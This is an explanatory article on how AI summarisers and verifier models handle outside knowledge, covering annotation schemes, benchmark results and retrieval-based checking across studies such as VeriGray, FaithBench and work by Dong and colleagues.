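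The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that studies disagree about whether models usually follow their memory or the supplied text when the two conflict. One study it cites found that models readily accept a coherent text that contradicts their memory if it is their only evidence, but favour their memory if they also see evidence that supports that memory. A model summarising a single source has only that text as evidence, which may be why most summaries follow the source even when it is wrong.

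### Larger models and stricter instructions

Larger models were more likely to depart from reports that contradicted them. The table gives the gap in percentage points for three families of open-weight models, with model size in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 7.2 (8B) | 26.1 (70B) |
| OLMo-3, after preference training | 11.3 (7B) | 24.7 (32B) |
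| Tulu-3 | 23.2 (8B) | 31.4 (70B) |

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models hold stronger beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably. The newest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, had the largest gap, although many of its failures were refusals.

None of this shows that larger or newer models add more facts when summarizing ordinary, accurate sources, but there is also no good evidence that they add fewer true ones. In VeriGray, GPT-5 invented far less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B but still often drew on outside knowledge.

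Telling a model to use only the source helps on average, but not for every model. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to "report ONLY what the document states" and to leave out the model's own knowledge and opinions. Across 15 models, overall faithfulness improved by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved by 17.5 points, but five models got worse.

Gemma-3 12B, one of the five, lost 6.6 points. Without the instruction, it often reported a false claim accurately and then added a separate note that the claim was wrong, which counted as faithful. The instruction banned such notes, and the model's summaries of reports about social groups became 26.3 points less faithful.

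## Why does checking a summary take commonsense?

People often disagree about what a document states, which makes an instruction to report only that ambiguous. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and readers fill it in without noticing. Chen and colleagues argued that a checker needs commonsense and outside knowledge to recognise true but unsupported statements. A checker also needs them to recognise supported statements, and the people who design such checks disagree about how much of this knowledge to allow.

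### From rewording to specialist facts

To see what a check relies on, we can write out the missing premise, which is whatever a reader must add to the source for the summary sentence to follow from it. The table lists five cases, roughly in order of how many readers could supply the premise. The first two come from Ding and colleagues' VeriGray dataset, and the third comes from Rashkin and colleagues. The last two come from *Verifying the Verifiers* by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), which studies the datasets researchers use to test verifiers.

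| In the source | In the summary or claim | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Moscow opened the "black box" of the Su-24 jet on Friday. F-16s shot down the Su-24 on 24 November. | Friday's black box came from the jet that F-16s shot down on 24 November. | Both sentences are about the same jet. |
| Eugene will host the 2021 World Championships without having to bid, as Osaka did in 2007. | This was not the first award without bidding. | Osaka's award came before Eugene's. |
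| *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes, *The Two Towers* for 179 and *The Return of the King* for 201. | The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. | These three films make up the trilogy. |
| A photographer called Richardson takes provocative fashion pictures. | Terry Richardson is a fashion photographer. | This Richardson is Terry. |
| A table of consonants in the Araona language includes [ɲ]. | Araona has the Spanish ñ. | The phonetic symbol [ɲ] stands for the sound of ñ. |

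Almost everyone would accept the first two sentences, but few readers could confirm the last without knowing some phonetics. Between these cases, there is no clear point where inferring from the source becomes adding to it. In another case from Seo and colleagues, a claim follows from a football report only if the reader knows that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same team.

The checker has to get the premise right even when it is plain arithmetic. One document in the same study lists the results of a malaria vaccine trial person by person. Five of the 14 people who received the vaccine became infected, as did all six who received a placebo, so the infection rates differ by 1 − 5/14 = 0.643. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, calculated 0.615 and rejected a claim that gave the correct figure.

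### Jackets, prizes and explosions

The VeriGray summary that restated Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets as six Masters titles depends on knowing that each jacket stands for one Masters win. Golf fans know this, and the journalist evidently expected readers to know it too, because otherwise the sentence would only tell them how many jackets he has. A reader who doesn't know it can't check the summary, but hasn't understood the article either, which is a good reason to treat this knowledge as part of reading the source.

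The summary that dated the Booker Prize's 46th year to 2014 depends on a less familiar premise, that the first year was 1969 and every year since has counted. The 46th year is therefore 1969 + 45 = 2014. It is easy to add 46 by mistake and get 2015. Few people could supply the founding year from memory, but the article's first readers didn't need it, because they already knew the year that the summary adds.

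Another VeriGray article, about an incident at a chemical plant, mentions an explosion there in July 2013. The summary calls that explosion "the last one". This assumes that the plant had no other explosion between July 2013 and the incident in the article, which the article doesn't state. The plant's manager or a local firefighter might know whether that is true. Anyone else could search the web, but finding no report of another explosion would not prove that there wasn't one.

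Most readers would probably assume it anyway. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the occasion requires, so a journalist who brings up earlier explosions would normally mention the latest. Ding and colleagues do not count pragmatic knowledge, which includes such inferences, as outside knowledge. They label the sentence Out-Dependent, but their own definition gives some reason to call it faithful. That reason is weak because the journalist may not have known about a later explosion.

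Few readers will know the premise about green jackets, but it is certain. The premise about explosions is easy to guess but hard to confirm. VeriGray gives both summary sentences the same label, which shows that a reader needs outside knowledge but not how risky it is to rely on that knowledge.

### What conversations leave unsaid

People who know each other leave out even more than journalists do. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, studied how language models fill in what is missing. In one chat, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither says so, and Johnny could be a nephew or Betsy's child from an earlier relationship, but most readers would draw the same conclusion. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial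 inference, meaning that the conversation suggests it without giving direct evidence.

The researchers had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise everyday conversations from two datasets. Two fact-checkers marked any passage that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it, but were told to accept common knowledge and logical inferences. A linguist on the team then sorted the errors by type.

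About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, against 1% of BART's. Because these are shares of errors, a fall in cruder mistakes, such as wrong verbs, could explain part of the rise, but not all of it. If the number of circumstantial inferences had stayed the same, the newer models would have had to make about 38 times fewer errors in total, and Alpaca's summaries had inconsistencies more often than BART's.

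Some of these inferences are weaker than the one about Johnny. In another chat, Peyton complains that Cameron still hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron's reply begins with "Honey". The summary refers to "their daughter Peyton". But Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and she is apparently his partner. The lines Ferracane and colleagues quote from Peyton and Cameron's chat would fit a couple just as well.

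Linguists invented the conversations in one of the two datasets, so there is no fact about who is whose child for a checker to look up. The checker can only judge how strongly the conversation suggests the added detail.

Ferracane and colleagues argue that circumstantial inferences can be reasonable in everyday conversation, where speakers omit what they both know. They are more cautious about medicine, where a summary that wrongly infers diabetes from a patient's discussion of blood sugar could do real harm.

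### How annotation schemes draw the line

A statement passes the "according to the source" test by Rashkin and colleagues if an imagined "generic hearer" would affirm it "with a chosen level of confidence". Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that culture and expertise affect the judgements of real annotators. They told annotators to apply the test strictly, asked five people about each text and used the majority answer. They also had to add rules along the way, for example on whether a surname is enough to identify someone. They argue that raters inevitably draw on their own knowledge of the world, and that users of the test must decide how much inference to allow.

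One of their examples contains an inference and an addition in one sentence. A journalist's summary described Blackpool's football team as bottom of the Championship and likely to be relegated. The article mentioned only that Blackpool, a Championship club, expected to play in League One next season. A reader who knows that League One is the division below can infer the relegation. "Bottom" is an addition, because a team can be relegated without finishing last. The annotators rejected the whole summary.

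Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave disputed cases labels of their own. Their 11 annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries by ten language models and chose between three labels:

- **Benign:** the passage is clearly unsupported by the source, but world knowledge, commonsense or logic backs it up, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is unsupported.
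- **Unwanted:** it is clearly unsupported and not benign.

The choice of which labels to count changes how models compare. If only unwanted passages count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten, with problems in 49% of its summaries. If all three labels count, the figure is 84% and it drops to joint seventh. (These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

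Ding and colleagues criticise both approaches. They argue that the generic hearer ignores differences in what annotators know, and that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. The FaithBench labels for their own examples support this. Two of three annotators called the sentence about the 2013 explosion questionable. The sentence that wrongly credited the golfer Camilo Villegas with tying a record got one "benign" and two "questionable" labels from four annotators. The definition of "benign" has also changed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes benign passages without requiring readers to find them acceptable.

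To apply VeriGray's Out-Dependent label, an annotator looks for a reliable web page that, combined with the source, establishes the sentence. This is an improvement because a second person can open the page and check. But the annotator must first decide whether the source supports the sentence on its own, and the definition doesn't specify which everyday facts they may use for that. It exempts only knowledge of language, which is itself hard to separate from knowledge of facts. For example, "green jacket" is arguably just another name for a Masters title among golf writers.

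Some of VeriGray's corrections are also doubtful. One article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changed this to Syrian airspace, and every FaithBench annotator marked the change as unwanted. Ding and colleagues call the sentence ambiguous, because "its" could grammatically refer to more than one country. But Turkey would hardly defend shooting down a jet by complaining that it had stayed in Syria. We can use commonsense to infer that "its" means Turkey's, so the original annotators seem to have been right.

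### How often people disagree

The studies measure agreement in different ways. Krippendorff's alpha (α), like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether an article fully supports a news summary | 89% of pairs of ratings; α = 0.69 |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or unwanted | α = 0.75 |
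| Bao and colleagues | The same, with benign counted as consistent | α = 0.68 |
| Bao and colleagues | The same, with questionable as a third category | α = 0.58 |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Which words in a summary are inconsistent | 67% overlap (F1) |
| Seo and colleagues | Whether a verifier's reasoning is right, and whether it is debatable | 52% of cases |

Rashkin et al. chose their news articles at random, while Bao et al. and Seo et al. selected difficult cases, so part of the spread in the figures comes from the choice of material. The three FaithBench figures are easier to compare, and they fall as borderline labels are added.

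Agreement between FaithBench annotators was sometimes as low as zero when they worked alone, but rose considerably after they discussed their differences. In a pilot with 30 summaries, many texts about sport used European terms that the annotators didn't know. Bao and colleagues removed such texts, which made the labels more reliable but also removed some of the clearest examples of summaries that take outside knowledge to check.

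Seo and colleagues looked for errors in the labels themselves. They collected 1,749 claims with source documents from 14 datasets and had four language models check each one. If a model disagreed with the dataset's label and three automatic judges approved its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the case. That left 344 cases:

- In 117, the dataset's label was wrong.
- In 159, the right label was debatable.
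- In 68, the model was wrong.

So when a model gave a well-argued reason for rejecting a human label, the model was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. But the researchers read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have influenced them. The wrong and debatable labels make up 16% of all the claims, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out many vague statements. Correcting or removing these cases moved MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, from second to fifth place among nine models.

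Outside knowledge was the main cause of ambiguity in only 20% of the debatable cases. Missing context, such as a document that gives only a surname, accounted for 38%, ambiguous language for 30% and rounding or precision for 10%. These categories overlap, because a reader who knows of the photographer Terry Richardson will find his surname alone less ambiguous than a reader who doesn't.

People can also miss an error. *Averaging Bias* investigates whether annotators who give one label to a whole summary reject it for a single unsupported sentence. Five language models judged each sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is unfaithful, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0, while averaging gives it 0.67. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five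 models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five.

Neither rule predicted the human labels well, with no correlation above 0.47. In a more persuasive manual check, an annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of the disagreement over faithfulness therefore comes from people overlooking errors, which a clearer rule about outside knowledge would not prevent.

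### What a strict rule would cost

A publisher could try to avoid these disputes by telling summarisers to state only what the source states. This would be easy for the chemical plant, because the summary could mention an explosion in July 2013 without calling it the last. The Booker Prize article needs more care, because copying the words "this year's shortlist" would mislead anyone who read the summary in a later year. The summariser would have to write "the shortlist in the prize's 46th year", which is faithful but awkward.

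"Nicklaus collected six green jackets" is safe but means almost nothing to a reader who doesn't follow golf. A strict rule would also exclude totals, such as the three fugitives, unless the source gives the total. Even rounding could be a problem. Seo and colleagues class a claim that American men weigh "around 198 pounds" on average as ambiguous, because the source gives 197.9.

Summaries of meetings and statements depend on inference even more, because they have to describe what people did by speaking. In a council transcript from the same study, the chair announces "motion carries". A useful summary would report that the council approved the plan, which is a very easy inference. But the claim being checked was that the council approved it unanimously, and OpenAI's o3-mini accepted this because nobody in the transcript had objected. Someone applying a strict rule should reject "unanimously"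 and accept "approved", but they can do so only if they know how councils vote.

Sometimes readers can disagree about even the basic description of an event. After the betting company Paddy Power deleted an offensive tweet, a spokesperson said it was a joke and the company had meant no offence. A summary reported that the company had apologised. Some readers would accept that description, while others would call the statement an excuse. A summariser that isn't allowed to interpret the statement has to quote it, which takes more space.

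The easiest way to satisfy a strict rule is to copy sentences from the article. When Rashkin and colleagues tested summaries of 200 CNN and Daily Mail articles, annotators found full support for 99% of the understandable summaries from a program that copied sentences, 87% of those from a program that wrote its own, and only 54% of those written by journalists. The low figure shows that ordinary professional summaries often break such a rule. It doesn't prove that the test was too strict, because some of the journalists' summaries did add information that wasn't in the article, such as Blackpool's league position.

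A strict rule would not end the disagreement, either. Seo and colleagues gave verifier models two prompts. One told them to accept anything the document strongly implied, while the other told them to use only information in the document and included nine worked examples. On the roughly 32 cases where outside knowledge caused the ambiguity, OpenAI's o1 accepted 84% of claims under the first prompt and 53% under the second. Under the stricter prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 38% and Qwen2.5 32B accepted 81%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may agree more closely. But people and models told to use only the document still have to decide whether reading [ɲ] as ñ goes beyond it.

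## Does looking up outside facts help?

A reader who doesn't know that [ɲ] stands for the sound of ñ can look it up, and so can a verifier. In experiments, outside facts have made some names in summaries more accurate but have done little to help verifiers judge faithfulness. Outside knowledge may also lead a verifier to accept a statement because it matches that knowledge, even when the source doesn't support it.

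### What a lookup can settle

Looking something up adds to outside knowledge, E, but doesn't change the source document, D, so it can't affect whether D entails a statement. It can still help in two ways.

One use of outside facts is to show that an addition is true. An encyclopaedia confirms that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so an editor who accepts true additions can keep "A pay dispute has closed a tower in Paris". But checking the fact does not make the sentence any more faithful to the strike report.

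The other is to supply a missing premise, such as the fact that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Whether the summary is then faithful depends on how much outside knowledge the rules allow, which can't be settled by consulting an encyclopaedia.

Checking whether a summary is true and checking whether it is faithful to its article require different searches. A search for "Jack Nicklaus six Masters victories" would confirm the summary even if the article said he had won only five green jackets. A search for "green jacket golf" would show only that a green jacket means a Masters win, so the number would still have to come from the article. A fact-checker should therefore look up the whole statement, while someone checking faithfulness should look up only the premise.

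### A detector that relies on memory

Cao and colleagues used the names and numbers they had labelled in BART's summaries to build a detector. It relies on what language models learned in training, so it needs no search.

Let e be an entity in a summary and c the rest of the summary. The detector uses two probabilities:

- prior probability = P(e | c)
- posterior probability = P(e | c, D)

The prior comes from BART before it was trained to summarise. BART takes the summary with a gap where e was and estimates how likely e is to fill it. The posterior comes from the gap-filling model that Cao and colleagues trained on XSum. This model takes the article as well as the summary with the gap. If a name has several parts, the model multiplies their probabilities, each given the parts before it, so a two-part name with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72.

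The source should contain little that points to a wrong name, so the name should remain improbable even when the model can see the source. False additions did mostly have low values for both probabilities. But supported entities and true additions both tended to have high posteriors, so the probabilities don't easily separate the two. The detector therefore also checks whether the entity's wording occurs in the source, as a third feature.

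A nearest-neighbour classifier combines the three features. It treats every labelled entity as a point with those features as its coordinates. For a new entity, it finds the 20 closest labelled points and assigns the new entity their most common label.

Cao and colleagues compared this detector with two simpler rules. The first calls an entity unsupported and false if its wording is missing from the source. The second also requires the prior to be higher than the posterior. The table gives the accuracy of each.

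| Method | Is the entity supported? | Is the entity true? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording missing from the source | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| Wording missing and prior higher than posterior | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| Detector with all three features | 93.1% | 90.95% |

About 85% of the labelled entities were true, so a program that called every entity true would have been right about that often. The detector's 90.95% is an improvement of about 6 points. At judging whether entities were supported, the detector was only 0.2 points better than a simple word match. The model's memory helped the detector judge whether entities were true, but it barely helped with judging support.

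A harder test asked the detector to sort entities into three groups.

| Correct label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 92.4% | 97.9% |
| True addition | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| False addition | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Recall is the share of each group that the detector found, and precision is the share of its labels that were right. The percentages fit a test with 89 false additions, of which the detector found 50. They also imply that it labelled at least 29 of the other 39 as true additions. Roughly one in five of the entities it labelled as true additions would then have been false, a poor rate for an editor who wants to keep only the true ones.

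The detector also has no label for intrinsic errors, because Cao and colleagues removed all 55 of them before the experiments. The experiments therefore didn't include real names used in the wrong role, as when BART wrongly placed a power station in a man's home town.

Researchers still work on checking facts from a model's memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) defines the task as scoring a claim from the model's internal signals alone, partly because a search can add up to several seconds per claim. In its example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" should get a high score, such as 0.98. That score is right for fact-checking, but it doesn't show whether a particular news item mentions Paris.

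### Using the detector to train a summariser

Cao and colleagues also used their detector to train a better summariser. They ran it on the names and numbers in XSum's reference summaries and gave each word a reward:

- −r, if the word belongs to an entity that the detector labels false
- P(word), the probability that an ordinarily trained summariser gives the word, in all other cases

The new summariser learned from the same reference summaries, but the penalty r discouraged it from imitating the suspect names. The table compares ordinary training with training at r = 4.

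| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entities that the detector labels true | 82.8% | 92.5% |
| Entities that do not appear in the source | 42.0% | 32.8% |
| DAE (support from the source) | 34.6 | 40.8 |
| FEQA (support from the source) | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap with reference summaries) | 45.1 | 43.0 |

The headline gain, from 82.8% to 92.5%, is weak evidence because the same detector provided both the training signal and the score. If the detector misclassifies a certain kind of false name as true, training won't remove those names and the score will count them as correct. The DAE and FEQA scores also improved, and they are better evidence because neither metric was used in training. Some of that improvement must have come from adding less to the source, since the share of summary entities that don't appear in it fell by nine points.

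Penalties on the reference summaries helped even though BBC journalists presumably got most of their facts right. Many of the penalised names must have been correct but impossible for the detector to predict, and a summariser would probably get those same names wrong if it tried to supply them. The penalty trains it to leave out details it has no reliable way to get right, even where the journalist knew them.

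### The fire at Wimblington

Anyone can inspect a database entry, so it can provide evidence that a model's memory cannot. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) used Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as links between items, such as the link from the village of Wimblington to its historic county, Cambridgeshire.

In the main example, a BBC article reports a fire at the company Plasgran in Wimblington. A summariser based on the language model T5 wrote that the fire was at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. A second program used Wikidata to change this to a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire. The BBC's own reference summary also names Cambridgeshire, but the article mentions neither county. The change made the summary more accurate, but it was still unfaithful because the correct county came from outside the article.

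In XSum's reference summaries, which were written by journalists, 59.9% of place names were not in the source article. Dong and colleagues followed every Wikidata link from the entities in each article and found 31.6% of these missing places one link away. That is about 19% of all place names in the summaries, so around 40% were neither in the article nor one link away.

Allowing routes of three steps instead of one barely raised the share of place names covered, from 59.8% to 60.3%. The average number of facts to search per article rose from 790 at one step to 5,365 at two. Wikidata has many gaps, and some details probably can't come from any general database. For example, if an article omits the town where a robbery took place, no link from the victim's name will lead to it.

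Finding a link doesn't prove the summary is right, either. A fire in Wimblington must also be in Cambridgeshire, because Cambridgeshire contains Wimblington. But Wikidata also links Barack Obama to Honolulu, where he was born, and that is no reason to think he gave a particular speech there. With 790 facts within one step of a typical article, some matches will be coincidences.

### Blanking out names and filling them in again

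Dong and colleagues first tried adding the linked facts to the end of the article. This raised the ROUGE-1 score from 43.7 to 44.8, but adding random words instead raised it to 44.4, so most of the gain did not depend on the facts.

Their main method works in three stages:

1. T5 writes a summary.
2. A program finds the entities in the summary and replaces each one with a blank.
3. A model called FILM reads the article and the blanked summary, and fills each blank.

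FILM has a separate memory of Wikidata facts. Each fact has a key made from its subject and relation, such as "Barack Obama, born in", and a value, such as "Hawaii". For each blank, FILM finds the keys that best match the context, retrieves their values and uses them to choose a name. This lets it search millions of facts without fitting them all into its input.

The next table shows how often the names matched those in the reference summaries. The first two rows cover place names in summaries written by T5. For the last two, the researchers blanked out names in the reference summaries instead, so that errors elsewhere in T5's summaries could not affect the results.

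| Test | Names missing from the source | Names in the source |
|---|---|---|
| T5's summaries, unedited | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| T5's summaries, refilled with Wikidata facts | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Reference summaries, refilled without Wikidata | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Reference summaries, refilled with Wikidata facts | 77.5% | 67.2% |

Wikidata helped in both tests when the right name was missing from the source. When the source contained the name, using Wikidata raised the score by one point on T5's summaries but lowered it by four points on the reference summaries, compared with a version of T5 that filled the blanks without the database. A model given many related facts may fail to choose a name that is in the article. Some of the names it chooses instead could still be factually correct, since the scoring would mark "New York City" as wrong where the reference has "Manhattan".

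The method did much worse on other types of name. For organisations, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 50.1% when the name was missing from the source and from 74.0% to 55.5% when it was there. Accuracy also fell in both groups for names of people. Dong and colleagues suggest that Wikidata may cover these types less well, or that the relevant facts are harder to pick out.

Three people, who could use a search engine, then compared 96 place names before and after refilling. They preferred the new name in 26.7% of judgements and the old one in 22.3%, and considered both wrong in 31.3%. Dong and colleagues report that the preference for the new names was statistically significant. But this was about 77 judgements against 64, and a gap that large would occur about 30% of the time if people had no preference. The improvement in matching the reference summaries is firmer evidence.

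Facts that change over time also cause problems. When Dong and colleagues ran their study, Wikidata listed Joe Biden as president of the United States, while XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017. A program that looked up "the US president" for an article from 2012 could have inserted Biden's name. PEGASUS made the reverse mistake when it put David Cameron in an article from 2020. Checking the article's date against the dates of each term would avoid the lookup error, if both are available. Places rarely move between counties, which may be one reason the method worked best on them.

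Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, used a similar approach for short biographies. Their program writes a template with labelled slots, such as "birth date", and fills them. In a small test with human readers, the biographies scored 2.08 out of 3 on factual questions when the slots drew on a trusted set of facts, and 1.46 when they drew on the input documents alone. Ordinary BART also scored 1.46, so the gain came from the facts, not the template.

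### Giving a verifier pages to read

These programs all change the summary, while a verifier only judges it. Ding and colleagues tested whether outside pages make that judgment easier. They gave GPT-5 the definitions of their VeriGray labels and asked it to label each summary sentence. In a second version, they also gave GPT-5 the three passages that best matched the sentence in a keyword search.

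The test measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful sentences that the verifier accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences that it rejects. GPT-5 scored 82.5% without the passages and 83.6% with them, the two best results in the test. The small verifier MiniCheck scored 60.8%.

Based on the published percentages, GPT-5 caught about 216 of 300 unfaithful sentences with the passages and 213 without them. It wrongly rejected about 72 of roughly 1,500 faithful sentences with the passages and 92 without them. The three extra catches could easily be luck. The drop in false alarms is more substantial, and it makes sense if the passages sometimes confirmed a premise that GPT-5 had doubted.

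This score leaves out the Out-Dependent sentences, which follow from the source only with outside knowledge and for which a lookup should matter most. Ding and colleagues report separately that GPT-5 recognised few of these sentences with or without the passages and mostly called them faithful, although it was right more often when it did use the Out-Dependent label.

The search was also unusually easy. The 3,030 passages came from web pages the annotators had saved while labelling those same Out-Dependent sentences. A verifier searching the open web would have to find the right page among billions, some of which contain errors. So poor access to facts is unlikely to explain the low recall.

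Ding and colleagues suggest that the models fail to detect when they are using their own knowledge. A model that has learned that a green jacket means a Masters win may read "six green jackets" as "six Masters wins" and miss the difference between the article and the summary. Retrieving another page about the Masters can't fix that. It may make things worse if the search uses the summary sentence as the query, as it did here, because the results will tend to confirm the sentence as a whole. The verifier needs to detect that the article alone doesn't support the summary.

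### Verifiers that already hold the answer

In 2023, an experiment showed how strongly a model's knowledge can influence such judgements. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave three language models pairs of short sentences and asked whether the first entails the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, to get pairs like this:

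- First sentence: "George Bush resided in Texas."
- Second sentence: "George Bush is a politician from Texas."

The second sentence is still true but no longer follows from the first. The researchers also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown. When a model answered "true", it was about twice as likely to wrongly classify the first sentence as entailing the second (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). About a tenth of the random pairs were valid by chance, too few to explain the effect.

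Names seem to trigger these memories. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other country and crop. Yet when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in such pairs with other common names, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. Part of its apparent skill at inference came from the familiarity of the facts. Telling the models to ignore memorised information made little difference.

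A verifier for summaries usually needs several sentences of evidence to check a claim, and one of them may be missing. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing some of the premises that a conclusion needs. A verifier should accept the conclusion when it has all the premises and reject it when it doesn't. The table shows how often three verifiers were right on school-level science facts and on claims from Wikipedia. The last verifier is a model trained specifically to recognise entailment.

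| Verifier | Science, all premises | Science, some missing | Wikipedia, all premises | Wikipedia, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Trained entailment model | 87.1% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 96.1% |

On the science facts, GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the conclusions that lacked a premise. It presumably supplied the missing premises from memory, since most models have learned facts such as that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer. GPT-4o mostly rejected incomplete evidence for the Wikipedia claims, which concern less familiar matters, such as the vote count in an Iraqi presidential election.

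The science results probably exaggerate the problem. One premise in that dataset is that a hemisphere of the Earth is a kind of place, and few people would reject a conclusion because that premise was left unstated. The trained entailment model looks safer, but it also rejected almost half of the fully supported Wikipedia claims. A stricter verifier can therefore avoid relying on memory and still often be wrong, because it misses inferences that the evidence allows.

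Knowledge can also make a verifier reject a statement that its source supports. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one but kept the instruction to grade against the reference provided, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed.

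On a set of science questions with randomly swapped reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers in the test matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Most judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the reference but conflicted with the judge's memory. When the swapped reference agreed with the judge's memory, accuracy hardly fell, which is good evidence that the conflict caused the errors.

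A judge like this might reject "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" even though the strike report gives that year. If so, it would penalise a faithful summary for an error in the source.

GPT-5 mostly avoided the problem. Its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost at most about three points in any test. Changing the prompt helped less than using a better model. A more forceful prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues note that they tested only question answering, so the results may not carry over to summaries.

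None of these experiments tests verifiers on pairs of unsupported additions that differ only in whether they are true, such as "a tower in Paris" and "a tower in Lyon" in a summary of an article that names no city. A verifier that judged only support would accept the true and false additions at the same low rate. If a verifier accepted the true ones more often, the difference would measure how much its outside knowledge skewed its judgments.

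Current systems try to prevent the problem with explicit rules. The judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) include "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge". Earlier results suggest that such a rule won't be enough on its own. The instructions also ask for an exact quotation from the evidence at each step when a conclusion needs several steps. This is more promising because an ordinary program can check whether the quotation appears in the source, though deciding whether it supports the step would still take judgement.

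The choice of judge can also change the result. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, looked at how models answer questions that a supplied text covers only in part. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of added claims found in Haiku's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.56, and in a Llama model's answers from 0.26 to 0.41. The gap between the two models was therefore wider under the stronger judge, but the statistical evidence for this change is fragile. As a judge, Haiku may have been lenient towards all answers, or especially lenient towards its own claims. The two models also write differently, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

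### Checking a news summary against several sources

Journalists often confirm a story with more than one source, and Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, built a system on that principle. It splits a summary into claims and collects three kinds of evidence for each:

- the first 2,000 characters of the source article
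- the opening sections of up to three Wikipedia articles
- five short extracts from a web search

Two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read all the evidence together. Each scores the claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports it) to 1 (the evidence fully contradicts it). If the average score is above 0.5, a third model rewrites the claim with as few changes as possible.

This design mixes truth with faithfulness. A claim that the Wimblington fire was in Cambridgeshire would get a low contradiction score, because Wikipedia supports it and the article doesn't deny it. Xie and Ni regard this as a strength, since Wikipedia can confirm details that the article leaves out. As a test of faithfulness, though, it lets true but unsupported statements pass. The scale also has no obvious score for a claim that the evidence doesn't mention.

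Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberate error. An automatic score for factual accuracy rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 across all the summaries, and from 67 to 69 for those with errors. The system left all 43 correct summaries unchanged, along with most of the incorrect ones. When Xie and Ni used a different model to extract and rewrite the claims, the system changed none of the summaries.

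The test could not have shown much benefit from outside evidence. Each error was a small wording change that made a faithful summary no longer match its article, so carefully comparing the two should be enough to find it. Wikipedia and the web would be more useful for checking added information that isn't in the article.

Three human readers were more positive. Their average rating for factual reliability on a sample of 50 summaries rose from 3.72 to 4.08, on a scale of 1 to 5. This is hard to reconcile with a system that edits only a small fraction of summaries. If it had changed five of the 50, those five would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points, when the largest possible gain is 4. The readers may have rated identical summaries differently, or the sample may have contained unusually many edited ones.

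The system already labels each piece of evidence by origin, so it could easily separate whether the article supports a claim from whether the claim is true. The models would first judge each claim against the whole article alone, then check only the claims that failed against Wikipedia and the web. An editor would then see that the article doesn't mention Cambridgeshire and that Wikipedia puts Wimblington there.

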